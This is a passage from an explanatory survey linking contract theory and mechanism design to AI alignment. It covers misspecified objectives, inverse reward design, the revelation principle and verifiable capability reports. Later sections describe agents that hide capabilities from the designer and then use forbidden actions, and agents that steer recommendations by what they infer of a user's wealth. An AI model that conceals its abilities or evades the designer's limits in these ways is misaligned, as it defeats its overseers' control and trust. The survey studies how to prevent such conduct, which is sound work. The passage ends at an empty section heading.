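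The guarantee depends on the agent having no large private interest in what it does. If some unknown action might be worth 11 to the agent apart from pay, the principal has to treat the known action as if it cost 36. The best share for her to offer then rises to 0.6, and her guarantee falls to (10 − 6)² = 16. If the private benefit could be 75 or more, as when the agent might steal most of the output, no pay rule guarantees her anything. The ban on negative payments also matters, because without it she could sell the agent the whole project for 75 and let it keep whatever it produced.

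### Are linear contracts still best?

Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro found in 1978 that linear contracts can be best in the worst case. According to Carroll, they assumed a particular form of effort cost and measured the principal's profit as a fraction of the total surplus. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes an extension in which the principal knows every action's cost and average output but not how the output varies. *Robust contracting under double moral hazard* (2023) extends the result to cases where the principal also contributes effort.

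The principal can do better by choosing the share at random. In *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) find the best lottery over pay rules, and every rule in it is linear. In the bonus example, the principal draws a share between 0 and about 0.62 and shows it to the agent before it acts. Her guarantee rises from 25 to about 38.2, because no single set of unknown actions is the worst against every share she might draw. The draw must not affect which actions the agent has. She does not need to commit to this lottery, unlike the one that sometimes refused an extension, because every share she might draw gives her the same payoff against the worst set of actions.

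Linear contracts lose their advantage if the agent can try one project after another and hand over the best result. Durandard, Vaidya and Xu (2025), in *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search*, prove that the principal should then use something like a debt. In the example, she takes the first 75 of any output and the agent keeps the rest. For an output of 100, this pays the agent 25, the same as the bonus that failed before. The agent still tries the free shortcut first, but goes on to the known project if the shortcut fails. The principal gets 75 either way. A half share guarantees her only 25 here, because an agent that finds a free and certain output of just over 50 stops searching.

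The same payment can be nearly worthless or the best available, depending on whether the agent gets a second try. A principal who doesn't know what the agent can do may also not know whether it gets a second try.

### Objectives that leave something out

Paying the agent a share of the output helps because the output the principal measures is everything she cares about. If she leaves something she cares about out of her objective, an agent with no interests of its own can still do harm.

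Suppose a client knows of two plans: an extension with 30 square metres of floor and large windows, and a windowless storeroom with 15. She asks a loyal contractor for as much floor space as possible. Of the two plans, the extension best meets that objective and is worth 6 to her, so she sees nothing wrong with the objective. But if the contractor can also dig out a windowless 40-square-metre basement, it will build that instead. The basement is worth only 2 to her because she wants daylight.

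*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives an early general model of such omissions. The principal cares about several attributes of the world, but her objective includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources, and the agent keeps raising its score for as long as it can. If this process ever settles, every attribute she left out will be at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could lower one of them slightly, put the freed resources into an attribute she included, and score higher.

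One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its owner values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the community's well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1, variety and well-being start at 7, and none can fall below zero. The total is 16. If the objective includes only revenue and quality, and the agent raises them together while lowering the other two equally, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and quality reach 7.07 and the others reach zero. Someone who checked the results while the total was still rising would conclude that the objective worked.

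The loss has no limit if the neglected attributes can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot keep making up for the fall. This result assumes that the attributes compete, the agent never stops optimising and the objective never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the principal can do better if she updates the objective as the world changes. The website's owner could stop the agent when the total reaches 20, or add variety and well-being to its objective.

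### How much would she have to say?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a fixed objective needs to contain to be safe. The principal states the objective before she knows which outcomes the agent can bring about. A very capable agent then learns exactly what is possible and does whatever scores best on it.

They compare the result with two baselines. The first is an agent that knows nothing about the world or the principal's wishes. It is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. The second is a capable agent with an objective unrelated to the principal's. It usually does far worse, because it can rearrange the world to suit that objective. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† set between the results of these two agents.

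Their main theorem says that to stay above the threshold, the objective must carry at least D/p bits of information about her true values. Here p is the average chance that the agent can bring about a given outcome if it tries, taken for the most attainable outcome. D measures how far the threshold is above what an unrelated objective would achieve. If ε is a small number just above that achievement, then

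D = V† log₂(V†/ε) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − ε)).

The division by p reflects the principal's ignorance of F. Any single good outcome she names will probably be infeasible, so she needs a list long enough to include a feasible one. If each outcome is feasible with probability p, she can expect to go through about 1/p of them before finding a feasible one.

Whether the bound is prohibitive depends on its parameters. With V† = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, roughly the size of a small photograph. If p is one in a trillion, it needs at least about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues have the harder case in mind. They describe a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid, where each outcome is an entire history of prompts, data and test logs, and any particular history is almost never attainable.

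The theorem assumes that knowing how much she values one outcome reveals nothing about how much she values the others. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that she values equally, with p now the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping would hardly help, but they assume that if one outcome in a group is out of reach, the rest are too. This seems doubtful for many groups that people care about. For example, at least one plan with windows is nearly always feasible, even if a particular one may be impossible. When p is close to 1, the bound falls to a few bits.

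They also prove that even an objective with very little information can be useful if the agent does not pursue it too hard. Under a mild condition, some objective combined with some penalty for departing from harmless default behaviour leaves the principal better off than the default. The recommendation website follows a similar pattern, with its total value rising before it falls. But the theorem doesn't specify how large the penalty should be, and a limited agent also does less good than it could have.

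### More options and different values

A loyal agent with more options can serve the principal at least as well as before, because it can ignore the new ones. But an agent with other aims may use them against her. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) call the range of acts open to an agent its reach, and ask when greater reach makes up for values that differ from the principal's.

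In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can encounter any of three boxes, each with an uncertain payoff, and choose whether to open it. Bob can encounter the same three boxes and two better ones. He shares Alice's beliefs and wants the same things. If each box is equally likely to turn up, Alice averages 0.67 on her own and Bob averages 1.9 for her, so she would gain from hiring him even if he kept a fee of up to 1.23. Herrmann and colleagues add that she could gain from hiring someone who actively tried to minimise her payoff, as long as his worst option was better for her than her own best one.

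Reach can also make a misaligned agent more dangerous. Suppose the client's alternative to the self-serving contractor is a handyman who can build a shed worth 3 to her. The contractor would build the extension, worth 6 to her, so she should hire it even though it ignores her wishes. But with probability s, it can also turn her front room into a showroom worth 0 to her and 13 to itself. Her expected value from hiring it is then 6(1 − s), so she should hire it only if s is below one half.

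Delegating one kind of decision is much easier to justify than delegating all of them. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal who would delegate every possible decision must expect to agree with the agent's preferences between acts once she learns its beliefs and values. For a single kind of decision, she can tolerate more disagreement, but she has to estimate which options the agent will have. A principal who knows only some of what the agent can produce may have little basis for that estimate.

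### Treating the objective as evidence

The agent could instead assume that the principal may have overlooked something. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent treat her stated objective as evidence of what she wants. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The setting she designs for has no lava, so her objective doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the objective literally will later drive straight through lava.

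Their robot assumes that she chose the objective because it works in the setting she had in mind. If r is the stated objective and v is one possibility for her true values, the robot takes the probability that she would state r to be

P(r | v) ∝ exp(β × V(r, v)).

V(r, v) is how well the robot's behaviour would score under v if it followed r in the known setting, and β reflects how good the principal is at choosing objectives. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each v is. An objective that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour where there is no lava, so the robot cannot tell which she meant. It therefore plans cautiously and, in simulations, goes round the lava.

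The same reasoning protects the client who forgot to mention windows. Suppose the contractor thinks she is good at choosing objectives and is equally likely to care only about space or to want daylight as well. Either way, she would prefer the extension to the other known plans, so her request for space doesn't change these odds. The basement would be worth 8 to her if she cares only about space and 2 if she wants daylight, for an average of 5. The extension is worth 6 in both cases, so the contractor builds that. If the contractor were 75% sure she cared only about space, the basement's average would be 6.5, and only a cautious contractor would still choose the extension.

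The agent can consider possible true objectives that the principal had no way to state. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the possible true objectives need not be the same as those the designer can choose from. The contractor can therefore wonder what she wants for windows even if its form has no space for them.

### What happens to honesty

This protection changes the client's reasons for being honest. Suppose she cares only about space and says that windows don't matter. A literal and loyal contractor would build the basement, worth 8 to her. The cautious one builds the extension, worth 6, because asking for space alone and asking for space with daylight lead to the same choice among the known plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend the robot to treat two objectives that lead to similar behaviour in the known setting as equally likely, whichever one the designer stated.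 This helps a designer who never thought about lava, but it also means the robot disregards the stated choice of a designer who thought about it carefully.

The client may now do better by lying. If she claims to want a darkroom, the windowless storeroom is the best of the known plans under her stated objective. The contractor concludes that she wants darkness and builds the basement if it can, which gains her 2 compared with telling the truth. If it can't, it builds the storeroom, which is worth 3 to her, 3 less than she would get by telling the truth. Lying is worthwhile if she thinks the basement has more than a 60% chance of being feasible.

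Honesty was always best in the assistance games described earlier, but in those games the human's message determined everything relevant to the robot's choice. Here the contractor uses her report only to work out what she would choose from K. If K contains two plans and there are no ties, she can obtain at most two outputs from any given F, however detailed her report is, and an honest report may not get her the better one.

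The client can tell the contractor more about what she values by stating objectives for more than one setting. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer gives a separate objective for each known environment, and the robot looks for true values that explain them all. Similarly, the contractor could tell the client about the basement and ask what she would want with and without it.

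| What she really wants | Plan her objective picks without the basement | Plan it picks with the basement |
|---|---|---|
| Space only | Extension | Basement |
| Space and daylight | Extension | Extension |
| A darkroom | Storeroom | Basement |

The three kinds of client now give different pairs of answers, so the contractor can tell them apart, and each client does best by answering honestly. But this works only for outputs the contractor describes to her, and a contractor with its own interests may prefer to hide some.

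## The revelation principle and the principal's report

The contractor removed the client's reason to lie by asking what she would want with and without the basement. According to the revelation principle, such a change is always possible, because for any agent there is another that gives the principal, when she reports honestly, what her best misreport would have got her from the original.

Take the contractor that averages the client's figure for the length of a garden wall with its own, which is 0. Her best strategy is to double the length she wants, so she asks for 12 metres to get 6. Now suppose the contractor doubles her figure before taking the average. If she asks for 6, the contractor treats this as 12, and she gets 6. She no longer has a reason to ask for 12, because she would get a 12-metre wall.

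The general proof works the same way. Let s(v) be the report that gets the principal the most when her true values are v, averaged over the feasible sets she considers possible. Build this strategy into the agent, so that a report r now produces

g(r, F) = f(s(r), F).

If she reports v honestly, the new agent gives her f(s(v), F), which is what her best misreport would have got her from the original agent. If she reports some other r, she gets f(s(r), F), which she could have got from the original agent by reporting s(r). She had already found s(v) at least as good as s(r), so she gains nothing by lying to the new agent.

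Myerson proves the revelation principle for groups by having a mediator work out the lies everyone would have told and apply the original rule to them. Anyone who wanted to lie to the mediator would also have wanted to change their own strategy under the original rule, but in equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the first version to Gibbard's 1973 paper, and several economists independently extended it later in the decade.

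### What the proof needs

The agent has to know the principal's strategy, and the principal has to know that the agent will apply it. A client who doesn't know about the doubling will still ask for 12 metres and get a wall twice as long as she wants.

The agent also has to commit to the new rule. Once the client has honestly asked for 6 metres, the contractor would prefer to skip the doubling and build 3.

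Finally, the report has to contain everything the strategy depends on. If the contractor's form offers only "short" and "long", the contractor can't work out which figure she would have given.

Even when all three conditions hold, the new agent still produces the outcomes that result from the principal's ignorance. Suppose the compromise contractor agrees to treat the extension as worth 3 to any client who prefers the loft, because the client would have reported that value. She can then report honestly and get the loft whenever the beams are strong. But if they are weak, she may still end up with the luxury conservatory, which she didn't know about when she chose her strategy.

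An agent that knows the feasible set F could do better than copy the principal's strategy. It could work out which report would serve her best given F and act on that report. She would then always get the best output on her menu, and honesty would be best for every F instead of only on average. But the agent would have to use its knowledge of F on her behalf, which goes beyond the revelation principle.

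The revelation principle doesn't show that honesty is wise with the agent the principal actually has. If her contractor takes a plain average, a client who honestly asks for 6 metres gets 3, even though a different contractor could have made honesty safe. Building her best strategy into the contractor doesn't improve what she can get either, so the self-serving contractor still delivers the extension.

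### Agents that play almost perfectly

Dube argues that software can supply much of what the proof needs. An automated bidder learns a strategy from data, the auction platform follows its published rules, and the client's description states her preferences. The strategy doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that when all clients report honestly, no agent could act differently and raise its client's expected payoff by more than ε. Then no client can gain more than ε by misreporting, because a misreport can only change which action her agent takes. The revelation principle is the case where ε is zero.

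For example, the best bid for the client who values an item at 200 in the first-price auction is 100. If her software bids 110, she earns 33.00 instead of 33.33, so lying can gain her at most 0.33. Allowing for small errors matters because nobody knows an efficient way to compute exact equilibria for games in general.

The result helps only clients whose agents already serve them well, because ε measures each agent's play by its own client's payoff. The result also holds the other agents' actions fixed, so it doesn't rule out the gain from understating costs in the two-firm market, where the rival's program reacts.

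When several people report, honesty may also be only one of several equilibria. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, gives an example in which a designer asks two people for their types, each either 0 or 1. Each person gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. Both telling the truth is an equilibrium, but so is both lying, which can leave the designer worse off. The designer can prevent this by allowing a third message that is better for each person than any lie. Once nobody lies, telling the truth is better still. No mechanism that asks only for types can achieve this.

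Whitmeyer proves that a designer can replace any mechanism with an honest one in every environment only if she assumes that people will play the equilibrium she prefers. If she can use payments freely, and people's types are independent and don't affect one another's payoffs, she can come as close as she likes to the original result without that assumption, using a mechanism whose only equilibrium is honest. A client who faces a contractor with a fixed rule doesn't have this problem, because what she gets doesn't depend on anyone else's report.

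### When the agent sets the price

An honest report can get the client the plan she wants and still leave her worse off, because the contractor can use the report to set the price. Suppose a loft costs the contractor 40 to build. One client in four values it at 100, and the others value it at 60. The contractor names a price, and the client accepts or refuses.

If the contractor knows nothing about a particular client, it can charge 60 and earn 20 for certain, or charge 100 and earn 60 a quarter of the time, for an average of 15. So it charges 60, and a client who values the loft at 100 gets a surplus of 40. If she tells the contractor her true value, it charges her 100 and she gets no surplus.

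| What the contractor knows | Price for a client who values the loft at 100 | What she keeps | Contractor's average profit over all clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proportions | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Each client's true value | 100 | 0 | 30 |

Every client gets a loft in both cases, so honest reporting only means that clients pay the contractor more. A client who values the loft at 100 would do better to claim 60 or say nothing. If the contractor expects this, it learns nothing from a claim of 60 and charges 60 anyway.

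Silence protects her only because most clients value the loft at 60. If more than a third valued it at 100, the contractor would earn more by charging everyone 100, and a client who stayed silent would have no surplus.

Silence also has a disadvantage if the contractor needs her values to choose a plan. If she gives the figure that would persuade it to build the loft instead of the extension, it also learns how much she would pay. She can safely give that figure if the contractor has committed to a price that doesn't depend on it, as in the menus with prices described earlier. Without that commitment, she has to weigh the better plan against the higher price.

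### Honesty without full commitment

Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, ask how much of the principle still holds when the party that designs the mechanism can't fully commit to its results. In their model, the designer receives the report, as the contractor does. They prove that the designer can still do best by asking the other party directly for her information, on terms that make honesty one of her optimal strategies, though she may not always choose it.

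To see why, suppose the contractor has 24 clients who each need one job this year and another next year. Each job costs the contractor 40. Eighteen clients value each job at 100, and the other six value each job at 60. The contractor can commit to this year's prices but not to next year's. It offers this year's job for 100 to anyone who reports a value of 100 and turns away anyone who reports 60.

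If all 18 high-value clients reported honestly, the contractor would know that everyone who reported 60 was telling the truth, and it would charge them 60 next year. A high-value client could then gain 40 by reporting 60 now and waiting. But if all 18 did this, the contractor would learn nothing and charge everyone 100 next year, so waiting would gain them nothing.

There is also an equilibrium in which 15 of the 18 high-value clients report honestly and the other three are among the nine who report 60. Next year, the contractor can earn 180 from these nine either by charging 60 to all of them or by charging 100 and selling only to the three, so it is willing to charge 100. A high-value client then keeps no surplus whichever report she makes, so she can do no better than report honestly. If all 18 were honest, however, the contractor would charge 60 to anyone who reported 60, and a high-value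 client would gain by misreporting.

The contractor earns 1,980 over the two years. It could make all 18 willing to report honestly by charging only 60 this year to those who report 100, but it would then earn 1,560. If it could commit to charging 100 in both years, it would earn 2,160, so the contractor also loses money by being free to change next year's price.

This result covers one informed party and doesn't always extend to groups. Evans and Reiche (2008), in *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle*, show that it extends to groups when payments are possible and no more than one member has private information.

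Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, restore full honesty by putting a device between the informed party and the designer. The informed party reports privately to the device, which then determines what happens in the current period and publishes a message. The designer learns only that message. Doval and Skreta prove that such devices can reproduce every equilibrium outcome with an informed party who always takes part and tells the truth. The message can be the belief that the designer should now hold about the informed party.

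In the two-year example, all 24 clients would report honestly to the device. It sells this year's job for 100 to five out of every six clients who report 100, and tells the contractor that they value the work at 100. It gives everyone else no job this year and tells the contractor that each has a one-in-three chance of being a high-value client. The prices and profits are the same as before, but the three high-value clients who used to hide their value no longer have to lie, because the device conceals it for them.

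The device can't control what the contractor does next year. Besides the usual conditions, Doval and Skreta therefore require that the designer's later offers be the best for the designer, given what it has learned. The client also has to trust whoever runs the device, since a leak would expose her to the higher price.

### When the principal writes the contract

Honesty cost the client money because the contractor set the price. Suppose instead that she makes a single final offer and can commit to walking away if the contractor refuses. She offers 40, the contractor just breaks even and accepts, and she keeps 60. The outcome is the same whether or not the contractor knows that she values the loft at 100.

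With more complicated contracts, the terms the principal proposes can reveal what she wants. Myerson (1983) addresses this with the inscrutability principle, which holds that she loses nothing by proposing the same contract whatever her preferences are.

Suppose a client who wants a loft would propose contract A, and one who wants an extension would propose contract B. Either client could instead propose a contract under which she says which plan she wants after the contractor signs, and the terms of A or B then apply. A contractor that would have accepted A and B separately will accept this one. The client will report honestly, because if she preferred the other contract's terms, she would have proposed that contract in the first place. Her preferences still determine the terms, but the contractor learns them only after signing.

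The principal can also gain by keeping her preferences out of the offer. Maskin and Tirole prove that, except in special cases, a principal whose private information doesn't directly affect the agent's payoff does strictly better than if the agent knew that information. She gains because the conditions on the contract are looser. The agent must be willing to sign, and if it has private information about its costs, the contract must also give it no reason to misstate them. If the agent knows what the principal wants, her terms must meet these conditions exactly. Otherwise, the terms have to meet them only on average across the preferences she might have.

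For example, suppose loft clients and extension clients are equally common. A loft client gains 3 if her terms can fall one unit short of what the contractor needs to sign, and loses 1 if they must give the contractor one extra unit of incentive to be honest about costs. An extension client gains 3 if her terms can fall one unit short on the incentive for honesty, and loses 1 if they must offer one extra unit for signing. If the loft client's terms fall short on signing and the extension client's on honesty, and each makes up the other's shortfall, both conditions hold on average and each client gains 2. Maskin and Tirole describe this as trade between the different types of principal.

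The principal's gain from keeping her preferences private often disappears when everyone is risk-neutral. Mylovanov and Tröger (2013), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal: The Quasi-Linear Private-Values Case*, note that in Maskin and Tirole's model, a risk-neutral principal would use the same contract whether or not the agent knew her preferences. But they find gains from privacy in other risk-neutral settings. When two people trade a good, the one who proposes the contract gains from privacy if each owns part of the good, but not if one owns all of it. With divided ownership, the other person doesn't know whether the proposer will end up buying or selling.

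A client may also know something that affects the contractor's costs, such as a history of damp in the roof, so the contractor has reason to study her offer for signs of trouble. Maskin and Tirole (1992), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II*, show that she can still secure a minimum payoff. In equilibrium, she does at least as well as under the best contract that gives her no reason to lie about what she knows and leaves the contractor no worse off than refusing, whatever the contractor believes about her.

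Balzer and Schneider (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment*, study parties who can publicly veto a proposal and return to the status quo, as when someone rejects arbitration and goes to trial. A veto can signal a strong case, so the best proposal may be one that some parties reject. Balzer and Schneider show that the designer need only consider proposals that everyone accepts if the parties first give information to a device that releases a blurred version of it after a veto. The result also applies when the designer has private information.

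### Personal agents that know the user's wealth

People who let AI agents read their email or personal profiles share much more than their preferences. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with this information in about 325,000 trials with 13 language models. They created 32 fictional users, all called Alex, by combining high and low settings for finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each agent searched a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes and recommended five. The users' requests were identical and gave no clues about their wealth.

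Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every field with enough valid results. The table shows how much higher the average recommended price was for wealthy users when agents could look up profiles. The figures average over requests for any suitable option, the cheapest, the best, and one within a price limit.

| Model | Flights | Flights, with financial information blocked | Insurance, per month |
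|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | −$2 | $56 |

Unlike the contractor that raised its price to 100, these agents couldn't change prices and earned nothing from an expensive ticket. A wealthy traveller who says only that she needs a flight may also prefer a better seat, so a higher price doesn't show that the agent served her badly.

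The evidence is clearer for requests in which users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, a gap of $208. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so most of Opus's large average gap came from other requests. The users were fictional and bought nothing, so the experiment can't measure how much real people overpay.

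Withholding information works only if the user withholds the right details. Blocking financial details nearly closed the gap for flights, but blocking employment details raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171. Agents could also infer wealth from email. When Claude Opus 4.8 could open only two messages, its flight gap was $248, compared with $59 when it could open all ten. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that agents that can open only a few messages concentrate on the financial ones.

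Not every user would benefit from withholding information. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, informed agents recommended wealthy users flights that cost $85 more on average and poorer users flights that cost $51 less. A poorer user who hid her finances might therefore see more expensive flights.

Stating a price limit worked better than asking for the cheapest option. It nearly closed the gap for most of the more capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may interpret "cheapest" relative to what it thinks the user can afford, whereas a limit in dollars leaves less room for interpretation. A traveller willing to pay $400 could take advantage of this by claiming a limit of $200. In the experiment, about a quarter of the listed flights met the limit. On a route where none did, she might be told that no flights matched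 and miss a $250 flight she would have taken.

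## The revelation principle and the agent's report of what it can do

Much of the client's trouble comes from not knowing whether the contractor can build a loft. She could ask, but a contractor that would rather build the extension has a reason to say the beams are weak.

Overstating an ability is harder than hiding one, because an agent cannot demonstrate an ability it lacks. A contractor with an engineer's certificate for its beams can withhold it when the client asks, but a contractor whose beams are weak has no certificate to show. When the true feasible set is F, the agent can claim any set G that contains K and lies within F, and its claim proves only that F contains G.

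Because of this asymmetry, the principal needs claims it can check. A contractor's unsupported claim that it can build lofts is no evidence that it can, and passing a test whose answers have leaked is little better.

### Claims that nest

In the textbook version of the revelation principle, anyone can make any report. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, asked when the principle survives if the available reports depend on the truth. Let an agent's type be everything it privately knows, and let M(t) be the set of types that an agent of type t can claim to be. The principle holds under their nested range condition:

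if t′ ∈ M(t), then M(t′) ⊆ M(t).

The condition is that an agent that can pass for another can also make every claim the other could make. It holds when agents can only hide abilities, because an agent that can claim G has everything in G. It can therefore also claim any subset of G, and those are the only claims an agent with just G could make.

To see why the nested range condition is enough, take any rule g that assigns an outcome to each report, and let s(t) be type t's best report. The honest version of the rule gives an agent that reports t the outcome g(s(t)). If type t claims to be t′ instead, it gets g(s(t′)). Type t′ could send s(t′) under the original rule, so by the condition type t could too. Since s(t) is type t's best report, type t gains nothing by lying. The proof for the client's report was the same, except that she could send any report, so there was no need to check whether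 a particular one was available to her.

### Small exaggerations

The proof fails when agents can exaggerate a little but not a lot. Green and Laffont gave an example with three types, which Strausz (2017) sets out in full in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*. One can think of the types as builders of different grades, who all prefer a large job to a small one.

| Builder | Grades it can claim | Job the client wants it to have |
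|---|---|---|
| Novice | Novice or experienced | Small |
| Experienced | Experienced or expert | Large |
| Expert | Expert | Large |

The client can get what she wants by giving the large job only to builders that claim to be experts. The experienced builder exaggerates and gets the large job, but the novice cannot exaggerate that far. No rule that gets honest reports can do this, because it would have to give the large job to any builder that claims to be experienced, and the novice would then claim that. A client who insists on honest reports therefore does worse than one who requires a claim one grade higher than the job needs and expects builders to exaggerate.

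Strausz repairs the principle by separating the agent's claim about its type from the evidence it presents. The client first asks each builder to state its grade without proof, and then asks for evidence. A builder that calls itself experienced must show the evidence that would let it pass as an expert. The experienced builder can do this and the novice can't, so all three can safely state their true grades. Strausz proves that this works for any pattern of evidence, provided that the rule specifies both the outcome and the evidence the agent must present. If the client can't directly demand particular evidence, she can get the same results by giving anyone who shows the wrong evidence an outcome that every type dislikes, such as no job.

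### Projects that an agent cannot oversell

A tech firm that wants a good programmer may rely on a hiring committee that prefers candidates with social skills. If the firm asks for certificates of coding ability, the committee can hide a candidate's certificates but cannot forge them. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Project selection with partially verifiable information*, study a similar problem in which the principal must choose exactly one project and the agent can understate a project's profit to her but never overstate it. This limit on the agent's reports satisfies the nested range condition, so the principal can limit her search to rules under which honest reporting is optimal for the agent.

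If the agent could report anything, the principal could do no better than to fix a shortlist of projects and let the agent pick its favourite. If all projects came from the same distribution, every shortlist would give her the same average profit, so she would gain nothing by asking the agent what it can do.

When the agent cannot overstate a project's profits, the principal can let the shortlist depend on the agent's report. Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that a rule makes honesty optimal if and only if it gives the agent its favourite project from a shortlist, and reporting higher profits never removes a project from that shortlist. Understating profits may therefore remove projects from the shortlist but cannot add any. This is the menu characterisation, with the shortlist as the menu and the agent choosing from it.

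For two projects, the principal does best by always keeping one on the list and adding the other only if its reported profit reaches a cutoff. If her profits are unrelated to the agent's payoffs, the cutoff should be the average profit. Suppose each profit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. With a cutoff of 5, she averages 5.63, compared with 5 if she doesn't ask and 6.67 if she could see the profits herself. When payoffs follow a normal distribution, the best cutoff falls as the agent's preferences come closer to hers.

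Under a rule of this kind, the client would learn whether a loft is possible, but she wouldn't get one. If the extension is always on the list and the loft is added when the contractor shows the certificate, the contractor has no reason to hide the certificate but will still choose the extension. To get the loft, she would need something like the acceptance standards described earlier, under which she sometimes refuses the extension.

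### Outcomes that have to be possible

A rule that acts on claims about feasibility can also prescribe something impossible. If the client's rule is to order a loft whenever the contractor says it can build one, a false claim leads her to place an order the contractor can't fill. The rule must specify a feasible outcome even after a false claim, although the contractor would tell the truth in equilibrium.

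Hurwicz, Maskin and Postlewaite (1995) address this problem in *Feasible Nash Implementation of Social Choice*. In their basic model, people trade goods under a rule whose designer doesn't know what each person owns, and the result must be feasible after every combination of reports, including false ones. If the rule takes four sacks of grain from a farmer who sends a certain message, a farmer with only three sacks must be unable to send it. Hurwicz and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the messages open to people have to depend on what they own. They rule out overstatement by requiring people to show whatever they claim to have.

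People can still understate what they own, and what the designer can achieve depends on what happens to the goods they don't declare. If they can secretly keep those goods, she can bring about a division only if it leaves nobody worse off than without trade. Anyone who would lose by the division could declare a tiny part of their goods and lose at most that part. This condition is also sufficient if there are at least three people, everyone always wants more of every good, and the designer knows their preferences. If people have to destroy what they don't declare, they lose more by understating, so it is enough that the division never leaves anyone with nothing.

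To make this work, each person reports everyone's holdings as well as her own. If all the reports agree, the designer applies her rule to them. If they disagree, the procedure identifies anyone who declares more of her own goods than all the others said she had. She cannot have overstated, so the others must be wrong about her. But the procedure works only if there are at least three people and they know one another's holdings. A client with a single contractor has no other reports to compare, so the client would need other builders who had also seen the beams.

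In a preface to the version reprinted in Trockel's *Social Design* (2019), Maskin recalls that the paper took 21 years to publish. Hurwicz kept delaying it, first to find out what would happen if people could destroy their goods, and then to allow for production. The extension to production is the closest to the client's problem, because the designer doesn't know what people can make. Hong (1995), in *Nash Implementation in Production Economies*, also lets people misreport what they can produce, as well as what they own and want. Hong constructs rules whose equilibria still give competitive market allocations, whether people withhold goods or destroy them.

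### Agents that report and then act

A contractor who hides the ability to build lofts gives up the chance to build one, because the client chooses from the plans the contractor discloses. But an AI agent often carries out the task itself, so it can deny having an ability and use it later.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) build a theory for this case, in which the designer knows neither what an AI agent wants nor what it can do. An agent's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can take, its beliefs about the state of the world, and the quality of the information it will receive before acting. A more capable type can pass for a less capable one, but not the reverse. They assume that if one type can pass for a second, and the second for a third, then the first can pass for the third. This is the nested range condition, which the three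 builders violate.

The agent reports its type, and the mechanism recommends a plan with an action for each thing the agent might learn. The report also determines the reward for each action, and the designer can forbid an action by making its reward infinitely negative. The agent then receives its information and acts. Bergemann and colleagues interpret the report broadly, so it could be a score on a capability test, a track record from a trial period, or any other behaviour that the designer observes before she decides what to allow.

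The mechanism must make the agent both honest and obedient, and checking each separately isn't enough. Suppose a contractor may have equipment for knocking through a load-bearing wall, which would save it work but weaken the house. The client forbids knocking through the wall only if the contractor admits to having the equipment. A contractor that has it can therefore deny having it and then use it.

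| What a contractor with the equipment says | Its payoff if it does the job as asked | Its payoff if it knocks through the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Admits having the equipment | 5 | Forbidden |
| Denies having it | 4 | 6 |

The contractor loses 1 if it lies and then does the job as asked, and it cannot disobey after an honest report. But it gains 1 by lying and then knocking through the wall. Bergemann and colleagues call this a double deviation. The client can prevent this by forbidding the shortcut whatever the contractor says, and a contractor that lacks the equipment loses nothing under that rule. In their model, the designer can likewise forbid every action her plan doesn't call for after a given report.

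By their revelation principle, if a mechanism can achieve an outcome in equilibrium, some mechanism can achieve it with an honest and obedient agent. As before, the proof builds each type's original strategy into the new mechanism, which now also recommends what the reported type would have done after sending its message. An agent that reports another type and then ignores the recommendation could have sent that type's message and taken the same action under the original mechanism, because any message available to the type it imitates was also available to it. Its original strategy was at least as good, so it gains nothing by lying, disobeying or doing both.

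### Which behaviour rewards can produce

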